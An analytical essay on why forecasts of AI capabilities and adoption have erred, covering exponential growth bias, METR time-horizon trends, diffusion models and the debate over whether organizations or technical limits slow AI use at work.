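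Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the classic experiments on this bias in 1975. They showed people a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and asked for a later value. The series follows y = e^(bx), so each number is e^b times the one before. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, explain that people's answers fitted a similar rule with a much smaller multiplier:

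multiplier people used = α × e^(βb),

where α was about 1 and β was usually below 0.2. In the series above, each number is about 2.7 times the last, but someone with a β of 0.2 multiplies by only 1.2. Over a few steps, growth that slow looks almost straight.

Seeing more data points did not improve people's estimates of growth. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers covering the same stretch of a series, with 20 seconds for each problem. For the series that rises from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100. The lines the researchers fitted to the answers imply a typical answer of about 780 from students who saw three numbers, 440 from those who saw five and 320 from those who saw seven. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth from the first few differences between numbers, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together.

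Scientists often cited the 1975 experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the original research flawed. Experiments during the pandemic nevertheless found the same bias. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed an almost straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%, although they were describing the past.

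The way researchers describe growth also affects people's estimates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group read that a disease was growing by 26% a day and another that cases doubled every three days, which is the same speed. The correct estimate was about a million cases. The median estimate was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and 90% of the first group underestimated, compared with 67% of the second. When the disease spread more slowly, doubling every eight days, the group given the doubling time had a median estimate that was slightly too high.

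People who forecast AI usually see growth described in doubling times, which are easier to work with. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 started from a doubling time. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in the spring of 2026 to 3.4 hours by December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the same experts expected only eight hours by 2030. Even if the horizon kept growing by the same number of hours each month as in their 2026 forecast, it would reach about 12 hours by the start of 2030.

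Exponential growth bias can't explain a forecast below the straight line. The experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, perhaps because many exponential trends turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. That expectation is sensible for most trends but has been wrong so far for this one. Students with 20 seconds per question are a poor model for these experts, though the bias may explain more of the general public's underestimates.

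### Growth rates from slower years

Forecasters usually do better when they start from a base rate, which is how fast or how often something happened before, but they have to choose which period to measure. METR found that the time horizon doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The table applies each rate to Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes.

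| Start of the period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

Cotra used the longest period. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, which she raised to 24 because progress might have sped up. After the jump to about 12 hours in February, she guessed more than 100 hours, which is close to the bottom row. Models had reached a working week by November, which is nearest to the middle row. Her first forecast was therefore too low because she chose too long a period, and her second was too high because she gave too much weight to a few months of very fast progress.

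Using the long period was defensible at the time. METR's original report had suggested that growth sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for the faster rate, according to *METR time horizons*. A longer record gives a more precise estimate than recent data alone would give, but the rate it estimates may no longer apply.

The data that forecasters extrapolate from can also be revised. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, adding 73 and removing 15, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though most of the models were the same. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. A forecaster who carefully extended the published trend in 2025 would have been too low partly because METR later changed its tasks.

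The trend is not necessarily an accident of the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's most skilled testers attempted the hardest tasks, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time.

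Slow base rates also affected the revenue forecasts of AI Digest's respondents, many of whom extended the growth of earlier years.

### Judging difficulty by human effort

People tend to expect tasks that are hard for them to be hard for AI. This tendency seems to have caused the largest benchmark miss in the AI Digest survey, where respondents underestimated scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that some ignored the benchmark's past trend and argued that its tasks were hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking ability would bring more scrutiny.

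Respondents made the same mistake on the survey's question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "high" rating required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known one. Respondents concentrated on inventing threats, which is harder for people than explaining known science, and many argued that models would struggle to invent something truly new. They seem to have been right, but the rating rose because of the second condition.

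METR's time horizon also measures difficulty by human effort, so it should predict poorly for some tasks. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a person needs therefore helps predict an agent's average success on tasks of that length, but is much less useful for a particular task. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

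Tasks that are easy to check are often much easier for AI than their length suggests. In early March 2026, soon after METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra thought AI agents could already do extremely well-specified software tasks that would take a person more than 100 hours, such as writing a web browser. Redwood Research describes AI as having the same advantage on very large software projects that are easy to verify and need few new ideas.

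Cotra's explanation is that long projects are often bundles of shorter ones. A team can usefully split up a month of software work, though not a one-hour debugging job. An AI that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on much larger projects, with some copies of the model assigning work to others. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. If it mostly works, the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by the time one person would need, could suddenly grow much faster than it has in the past.

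Forecasters who misjudge how difficult a task is for AI can err in either direction. In 2016, AI researchers predicted dates that were too early for folding laundry and decades too late for proving publishable theorems. On their own, such misjudgments make forecasts less accurate but not consistently too low. They could produce a consistent underestimate if forecasting questions were mostly about tasks that turn out to be easy for AI.

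### Methods that arrive after the forecast

The clearest evidence that new methods cause underestimates comes from OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the AI Digest survey was open. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before its release were too low, while those made afterwards were not.

O3 was a reasoning model. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. *METR time horizons* links the faster growth since 2024 to rising spending on this kind of training. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of the computing budget that spending on it can no longer rise as quickly.

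A trend forecast already includes the effect of earlier inventions, so a new method doesn't automatically make it too low. Transformers, larger datasets and better chips all contributed to the 196-day doubling time. The forecast is too low only if the next method brings more progress than past ones, or brings it sooner.

Benchmark records also respond to success and failure unequally. If a company's new method fails, the best score stays where it was, and if it works, the score rises. Only one company has to succeed. Suppose that five laboratories each have a 20% chance of finding a method that beats a certain score within a year, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

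1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

A forecaster who considers five laboratories one at a time sees five unlikely events and may miss that at least one of them is likely to happen. That chance is lower than it would be if the laboratories were independent, because they use similar methods and hire each other's staff.

AI may now also be speeding up the search for new methods. Lifland and colleagues had built that possibility into their forecasts and still underestimated it. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. By this they mean, roughly, AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, all of them thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

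### Adoption needs every step to succeed

An organization that adopts AI needs several things to go right. An insurer that wants AI to process claims might have to choose a product, get legal approval, connect the product to its records, train its staff and change its rules about who signs off a payment. If each of the five steps is 80% likely to succeed on time and they are independent, the chance that all of them do is

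0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ = 33%.

Psychologists have found that people generally overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. This bias alone could lead forecasters to underestimate capability gains, since a benchmark record needs only one laboratory to succeed, and to overestimate adoption, since a project inside a firm needs every step to succeed. A manager who sees good odds at each step may expect the whole project to work.

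The steps are rarely independent in real firms, which raises the odds of completing all five. Suppose half of all insurers are well run and have a 95% chance at each step, while the other half have a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but 44% of insurers now finish all five steps, because success is concentrated in the well-run firms. Failure is also often only a delay. If the firms that fail try again each year with the original 33% chance, 70% will have succeeded after three years. The need to complete every step therefore explains why adoption is late better than it explains why adoption might never happen.

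A related mistake is the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, psychology students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average and took about 56. They pictured the work going to plan and gave little weight to their own past delays.

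The Census Bureau's survey partly supports the planning fallacy as a cause of AI adoption errors. US firms overestimated their future AI use in late 2023, as the fallacy would suggest, but their forecasts were about right by 2025 and too low in 2026. The survey covers only whether a firm will use AI at all, which may require just a subscription and so involve fewer steps that could be delayed. Electronic health records, whose promised savings did not appear, required many more changes.

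### Buying and using

Even if a firm buys a technology on schedule, its staff may not use it. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999), Fichman and Kemerer named this difference between purchase and use the assimilation gap. They compared when firms bought three kinds of software tools with when the firms started using them. The gap was moderate for relational databases, which store information in linked tables, and for programming languages that need less code than older ones. It was very large for CASE tools, which automate parts of software design.

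The gap may be wider for technologies that become more valuable as more firms adopt them, because a firm may be encouraged to buy early in the hope that the technology will become the standard. It may also be wider when staff must learn a great deal before they can use the technology.

Suppose 50 of 100 firms buy a tool within three years but only 10 use it in their regular work. A forecaster who looks only at sales would think the tool is halfway to universal use and expect the other 50 firms to buy it. But if most buyers are disappointed, sales may stop. Fichman and Kemerer therefore recommend recording when firms deploy a technology as well as when they buy it.

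Swanson quotes their definition and notes that it also allows for other pairs of events. For AI, the most useful comparison might be between first use and use in most of a firm's departments. Over half of US firms that use AI use it in three business functions or fewer, so a forecast based on how many firms use AI could greatly overestimate how widely it is used within them.

This mistake is less likely with AI revenue than it was with software sales in the 1990s, when a company could buy a thousand licenses and leave them unused. Most of the money that Anthropic earns from heavy users depends on how much they use its models, so its revenue falls if they stop. A customer may still gain little from the models it uses.

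### Watching the keenest users

Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* divides adopters of a technology into innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. Innovators will tolerate faults and learn a new tool for its own sake. The early majority usually want to see that it works for people like them. Forecasters often talk mainly to innovators and early adopters, because they are a new technology's only users, and then assume that everyone else will behave the same way.

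Rogers also described pro-innovation bias, the assumption that a new technology is good and that everyone should adopt it quickly. Researchers with this bias treat slow adopters as a problem and rarely ask whether they had good reasons to wait. Fichman (2004), in *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, found that most research on information technology still assumed that innovations were beneficial.

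A better technology doesn't always spread. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retells Rogers's example of the QWERTY keyboard, which arranged its letters to slow typists down because early typewriters jammed. August Dvorak designed a more efficient layout in 1932, but it never caught on, even after computers had removed the risk of jams. People had already learned QWERTY, so a forecast based only on the merits of the two keyboards would have been badly wrong.

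Companies that sell a technology also have a reason to forecast fast adoption, because such forecasts may make buyers fear being left behind. Analysts who sell market reports to those companies may share that financial interest. Cerner, which sells electronic health records, helped pay for RAND's forecast of large savings. If financial interest were the main cause of error, sellers' forecasts would usually be higher than independent ones, but for AI revenue in 2026 they were not. Anthropic's projection was lower than a simple extension of its past growth. A company that plans to sell shares may prefer a target it can beat.

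Commercial interest may also explain why some capability forecasts have been too high, since leaders of AI companies have been among the few people who somewhat overestimated capability. It can't explain why most capability forecasts have been too low.

### Fitting a curve to the first few years

Diffusion researchers try to avoid such judgments by fitting a curve to the number of users so far. In 1969 Frank Bass expressed Rogers's idea as an equation:

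dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, and 1 − F is the share who have not. Among those who have not, the rate of adoption is p + qF. The number p is how readily people adopt on their own, and q is how strongly existing users influence the rest. Langrené and colleagues give the solution:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t)).

With the common textbook values p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and t in years, adoption in the Bass model is about 4% after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. Adoption is fastest at t = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q), or about 6.2 years, when 46% have adopted. A forecaster who extended the first year's 4% in a straight line would expect 40% after ten years, about half the model's figure.

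Fitting the equation to early data also biases its estimates. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien used records of 12 innovations and simulated data to study this bias. The estimated number of eventual users was often close to the number who had already adopted, as if the technology had almost finished spreading. In situations like those marketers face, the estimates of the final market and p can each be 20% too low, and the estimate of q can be 30% too high.

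These errors arise because it is hard to tell from early data where the curve will end. In the first few years, a small market that fills quickly looks almost the same as a large one that fills slowly. Adding parameters to the model made its estimates shift more as new data arrived. If all three errors occurred together in the example above, the forecast would be 29% instead of 33% after five years, and 71% instead of 81% after ten.

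Fitted curves therefore tend to underestimate how many people will eventually adopt a technology, which is the opposite of what the asymmetry predicts. The overestimates of adoption must come mainly from people's judgment, or from assuming that nearly everyone will eventually adopt. In *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) pooled 213 applications of diffusion models so that a forecaster could start with an estimate based on earlier products and adjust it as new data arrived. This is a partial remedy because it only helps if the new technology spreads like the old ones, and AI at work has already spread faster than the personal computer.

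### Steep trends and many parties

A rival explanation is that forecasters underestimate whatever is already changing quickly and overestimate whatever needs many parties to change at once, whether the forecast is about capability or adoption. The table applies this explanation to scored forecasts.

| Forecast | Already changing quickly? | Needs many parties to change together? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
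| AI benchmarks, from 2022 | Yes | No | Too low |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Yes | No | Too low |
| Solar installation | Yes | Less than most energy projects | Too low |
| Progress in green hydrogen and carbon removal by 2024 | No | Yes | Too high |
| Savings from electronic health records | No | Yes | Too high |
| US firms' use of AI since 2025 | Moderately | No, each firm can decide alone | Small |

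The rival account explains the two strongest counterexamples to the asymmetry, AI revenue and solar installation. Both are closer to adoption than to capability, yet forecasters underestimated them. A customer can spend more on AI without anyone else's agreement, and a household can install solar panels without changing how it uses electricity. A hydrogen plant, by contrast, needs cheap renewable power, pipelines and industrial buyers at about the same time.

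The Forecasting Research Institute tournament gives some support to the first half of the account. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, and their AI forecasts were far below the actual results. The evidence would be stronger if the trend rule had beaten them on the AI questions alone, but the institute's published comparison combines all 38 questions.

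The account does not fit some fast-moving quantities. AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the *AI 2027* scenario projected faster progress than occurred in 2025. Epoch AI found that some respondents expected scores to rise quickly once a benchmark reached the steep part of its S-shaped curve, while others knew that companies were working hard to improve on that test. Both arguments were reasonable, but the best score stayed below 90%. People who know about steep trends can overestimate them, so the account fits the general public and cautious experts better than it fits people who already expect rapid progress.

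The forecasting error on MATH is also hard to attribute to ignoring trends, because the benchmark was only a few months old and had almost no trend when Hypermind's forecasters predicted scores on it in 2021. New methods explain the error better.

The account also risks being circular, because a trend often looks steep only after the results are in. A fair test would measure each quantity's growth before the forecast and list in advance whose decisions it depends on. Solar costs and AI revenue would qualify, since both had been changing quickly for years. The second half of the account has less evidence behind it, with only three cases (hydrogen, carbon removal and electronic health records), and someone could have picked them because they disappointed. Still, it fits the scored forecasts better than the asymmetry does, and the arithmetic of five steps gives a reason to expect it.

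### Which questions people ask

Forecasting tournaments need questions with clear answers, so they favor benchmarks that a computer can grade automatically, and reinforcement learning also works best on tasks of this kind. Tournament questions about AI capability therefore concentrate on the skills that have improved fastest. Some companies add to the effect by training for well-known tests, and Epoch AI notes that some employees' job is to raise the SWE-bench Verified score.

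Forecasters knew which benchmark they were predicting and could have allowed for this, so it doesn't excuse their low forecasts. But it limits what those forecasts show, because a person might underestimate scores on programming contests and still overestimate how well AI does an ordinary programming job. The experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial with programmers made the second error.

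METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge all their work than when automatic tests do. RE-Bench, the machine learning benchmark in the AI Digest survey, gives quick feedback and has few things happening at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. In Newsroom America's report on METR's November 2026 update, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new open-ended tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

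Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that people who extend benchmark trends now overestimate AI at real work. He compares time horizons, meaning the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either extrapolation predicted.

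Uncertainty about human completion times is too small to explain gaps of that size. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the two sets of tasks differ in more than length, because the work a company's own researchers give to AI may rely on unwritten knowledge, while METR's tasks are self-contained. A forecaster could therefore guess too low on METR's measure and too high on OpenAI's in the same year.

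## Is slow adoption due to organizations or to the technology's limits?

Organizations and the technology's limits both slow adoption, and which matters more depends on the kind of work. Programmers took up AI agents within months once the models were good enough. In most other work, people doing the same task differ widely in whether they use AI, and the models' limits can't fully explain that. Forecasters need to know which cause is stronger because a better model will raise use quickly if weak technology is the obstacle, but will change little if organizations are.

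### Narayanan and Kapoor: institutions set the pace

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of the organizational explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate four stages: new AI methods, products built on those methods, people's decisions to use the products, and the changes in firms, laws and habits that let use spread. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect economic effects to take decades even if research speeds up greatly.

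Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is strongest for decisions where errors can do serious harm. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems relied on regression, a decades-old statistical method, with a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because testers can't foresee every situation a complex model will meet.

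Their example of what can go wrong is a tool from Epic, which sells software to hospitals. It predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was partly relying on the treatment it was supposed to prompt.

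That example also supports the view that the technology's limits slow adoption, since hospitals did adopt the tool and it failed because it was a bad product. Regression may also survive in courts and insurance partly because newer methods predict only slightly better on small tables of data. If so, caution is slowing adoption less than it seems.

Self-driving cars fit the argument better. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars had to learn on real roads, and developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed, so the process took over two decades. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra restates this as two delays: developers have to wait for a system to encounter enough real failures to learn from, and people are reluctant to be the test subjects.

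The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI will not be slow to diffuse. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that claims of rapid adoption often confuse access with use. For example, most doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

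They also pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to thinking automatically, and use rose dramatically. Use had been low because users did not pick the better model from a menu, not because the models were weak or organizations were rigid.

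In *Lizka's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lizka similarly argues that people too often attribute slow adoption to poor performance plus some delay as the technology spreads. The post lists other obstacles, including the difficulty of checking AI's work, laws that require a human, and bad interfaces.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. That makes the thesis hard to test with benchmarks, but data showing that use spread quickly and deeply after each breakthrough would count against it.

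### Patel: the models can't yet do the job

Patel argues that slow diffusion is an excuse, based on the comparison with hiring people and his own attempts to use AI. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he reports spending over a hundred hours building tools from language models for his podcast. He wanted them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, which are short tasks that involve only text. He rated the results five out of ten. His business is small and keen on AI, and it has no procurement department that could have slowed adoption.

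The problem, he argues, is that the models don't improve with practice, and a user can only rewrite the instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. The models pick up his preferences during a session but lose them when it ends. He thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person.

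In his December 2025 essay, Patel described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because nobody will pay to train one model on the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, when a person can learn both.

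An AI as able as a good recruit could still take longer to bring into a firm, because firms have spent generations building contracts, supervision and insurance around human employees. If a model makes an expensive mistake, for example, a firm may have no settled rule about who is responsible.

The tractor is a historical parallel for Patel's view. American farmers took decades to replace their horses. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), by Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, explains the delay without the obstacles that economists had often assumed. Its model, in which farmers simply chose the more profitable method, matched the slow spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960. Early tractors were poor and kept improving. More importantly, low farm wages kept horses competitive, although horses needed more labor.

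Suppose that plowing an acre costs $10 and one hour of labor with a tractor, or $4 and four hours with horses. At an hourly wage of w dollars, the tractor is cheaper when

10 + w < 4 + 4w, which means w > 2.

If a better design cuts the $10 to $7, the tractor is worth buying once the wage passes $1. Farmers who paid different wages would therefore be right to buy tractors years apart. Firms that wait to use AI may likewise be right that it isn't yet worth the cost. Manuelli and Seshadri's model matches the historical record, but that doesn't prove farmers faced no obstacles, because a model with obstacles might match it too.

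### Amodei: fast, but not instant

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, partly accepts both explanations. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that he saw two exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy.

His example was Claude Code. Any programmer can install it easily, yet programmers at large companies start using it many months after those at startups. Lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and someone has to set it up for everyone. Leaders have to be convinced that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. He said that many firms were taking shortcuts through their usual buying process because the product was so useful.

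Amodei also agreed that the models fell short in some areas. Patel asked when AI could replace a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei said models first had to become reliable at operating a computer. Their score on the desktop benchmark OSWorld had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months, but he did not think that was enough.

Amodei and Patel disagreed about learning on the job. Amodei said that programmers seldom complain that Claude Code lacks experience at their company, because it reads the company's code at the start of a task. Patel replied that few other jobs have a written record as complete as code.

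Amodei thought that AI able to do the work of a "country of geniuses" might arrive within one or two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one to five years later. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it ordered $1 trillion a year of computing for late 2027 and its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Because of this uncertainty, it bought less, and it has since been short of computing capacity. Amodei has a commercial reason to describe adoption as fast, but his purchases suggest that he still underestimated it.

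### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what we should see if one cause were dominant. Amodei's view falls between the two columns.

| Situation | If organizations are the main limit | If the technology is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A better model arrives and firms change nothing else | Use rises little | Use rises within months |
| Workers do the same task with the same models on sale | Use varies with the worker and employer | Use is similar |
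| The same models reach two regions | Use varies with how firms are managed | Use is similar once the mix of jobs is the same |
| Errors on a task are costly | Use stays low even after AI becomes reliable | Use rises once AI becomes reliable |

### Does a better model raise use within months?

In programming, adoption rose quickly once the tools improved. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). You and Bye report that Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and most firms can't have redesigned their work in three months. This favors Patel and Amodei, because it suggests that the technology's limits had been holding adoption back.

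The revenue also came sooner than Patel expected. In December 2025 he predicted that AI companies would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, once they had made significant progress on learning from experience. By August 2026 the whole generative AI market was already approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate that You and Bye cite. Companies evidently didn't need models that learn as people do to sell a lot of AI. But Patel puts the world's wages at over $50 trillion a year, so even the whole market's revenue is less than 0.5% of that.

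Programmers may be an exception, because they can often adopt a tool without asking anyone else to change. Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that coding's rapid growth was "a statement about societal diffusion".

Outside programming, the better models have had much less visible effect. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that among workers who used generative AI at all, the average time spent using it for their jobs was flat between November 2024 and May 2026, even though models improved enormously over those 18 months. Experienced users may have increased their use while newcomers, who probably use AI less, held the average down. But the share of US firms using AI also grew steadily, without a jump after the strong models of late 2025.

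These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view over Amodei's. They aren't clear evidence against Patel, who would say that models got better at programming but remained poor at learning other jobs. A model that could learn on the job would test the two remaining views, because Patel expects it to earn trillions, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to face the same institutional delays as earlier models.

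People also still do some of the work that agents seem to do alone. Google announced in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not published it. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Outside software, a firm that wanted a similar result would first have to write down thousands of lines of what its staff know.

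### Why do people doing the same task differ?

Bick and colleagues surveyed 13,920 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each person the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for.

The researchers assume that worker i uses AI for task t when the gain in productivity is greater than the cost of adopting it:

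g_t > μ_t + ξ_i + ε_it.

Here g_t is the gain from using AI for the task, and μ_t is any barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a ban on sharing confidential data. The term ξ_i is how hard worker i finds it to adopt AI for any task, and ε_it covers everything else. Patel thinks that g_t is small for most work, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that μ_t is large, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

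Researchers estimate g in advance with exposure scores, which they make by judging which tasks AI could speed up. Bick and colleagues compared six such scores with actual use across occupations. The best explained 53% of the variation and the worst less than 1%. Across tasks, the best explained 44%. What AI can do is therefore a good guide to where people use it, but about half of the variation remains unexplained.

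| Occupation | Use predicted from exposure | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers use AI less than predicted because they have fixed procedures, confidential data and little reason to experiment. Chief executives and teachers have more say in how they work. This supports the organizational explanation, but the scores behind the predictions are opinions about what models of GPT-4's ability could do, so they may overrate how useful AI is at a reception desk. Some occupations also had as few as 20 respondents. If only 20 construction equipment operators answered, chance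 alone could move their figure by about 20 points either way.

Differences between people who do the same task are harder to blame on the technology. Reading documents to gather technical information is the task with the highest AI use, yet 39% of the people who do it don't use AI for it. The task explains only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. The task and the individual worker together explain 44%, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the increase. Some people use AI for most of their work, while others with similar work don't use it at all.

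The term for the individual also includes the employer's effect, so the survey can't show whether reluctant workers or restrictive firms matter more. It does suggest that experience increases use. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks, out of an average of 4.7, than newer users with similar jobs.

Those early users may have been keener on AI to begin with, so the researchers also compared people in the same broad occupation, some of whose other tasks were ones for which most people use AI. When having more of these tasks raised a worker's AI use on other tasks by 10 percentage points, the worker was 5 to 7 points more likely to use AI on a given task. The comparison assumes that keen users don't seek out jobs with such tasks, and it was too weak to be useful within narrower occupations. If the result is right, AI use will keep deepening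 for years even if models stop improving and organizations don't reorganize.

Firms also seem to affect adoption. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combined surveys of workers and firms and found that AI use is much higher in the United States than in Europe. Differences in workers and in types of firm explain an important part of the gap. AI use was also closely linked to whether firms encourage it and to how they manage their staff. The gains from computers in Britain were likewise closely linked to management practices.

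Firms on both continents can buy largely the same models, so the technology's limits can't easily explain the gap. But the study doesn't establish cause and effect. Managers may encourage AI mainly where it already works well, so its usefulness could explain both the encouragement and the use.

### Reliability and cost

All three accounts treat unreliable AI as a real obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the capability–reliability gap, meaning that a system can do a task but not dependably enough to work unsupervised. They co-wrote a February 2026 paper that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind accuracy.

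The cost of an error can decide whether using AI makes sense. Suppose that a person needs T minutes for a task and AI gets it right with probability p. Somebody checks every result, which takes c minutes, and redoes the task when they find a mistake. They miss a share m of the mistakes, and each missed mistake later costs L minutes to put right. Ignoring the time the AI itself takes, the expected cost is

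c + (1 − p)(1 − m)T + (1 − p)mL.

Let the task take 60 minutes, the check 15 minutes and a missed mistake 100 hours. The person, for simplicity, never makes such mistakes.

| AI's success rate | Mistakes the check misses | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 77 minutes |
| 99% | 20% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 5% | 33 minutes |

At a 95% success rate with ordinary checks, AI wastes time, so a firm is right not to use it. Either a more reliable model or a better checking procedure with the same model would solve the problem. If no mistakes were missed, the first row would be 18 minutes. Whether we blame the technology or the organization depends on which we assume could have changed.

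Cost can also limit adoption. Bick and colleagues cite a study of German workers in 2024 by Lindenlaub and colleagues, who linked a representative survey to administrative records. Exposure scores predicted use only moderately well there too. Lindenlaub and colleagues explain the gaps with a model in which people use AI only where it has an advantage. A highly exposed occupation can have low use because its workers are still more productive than the AI, or because the AI is costly to use. Slow adoption can then be a sensible choice, as with the tractors.

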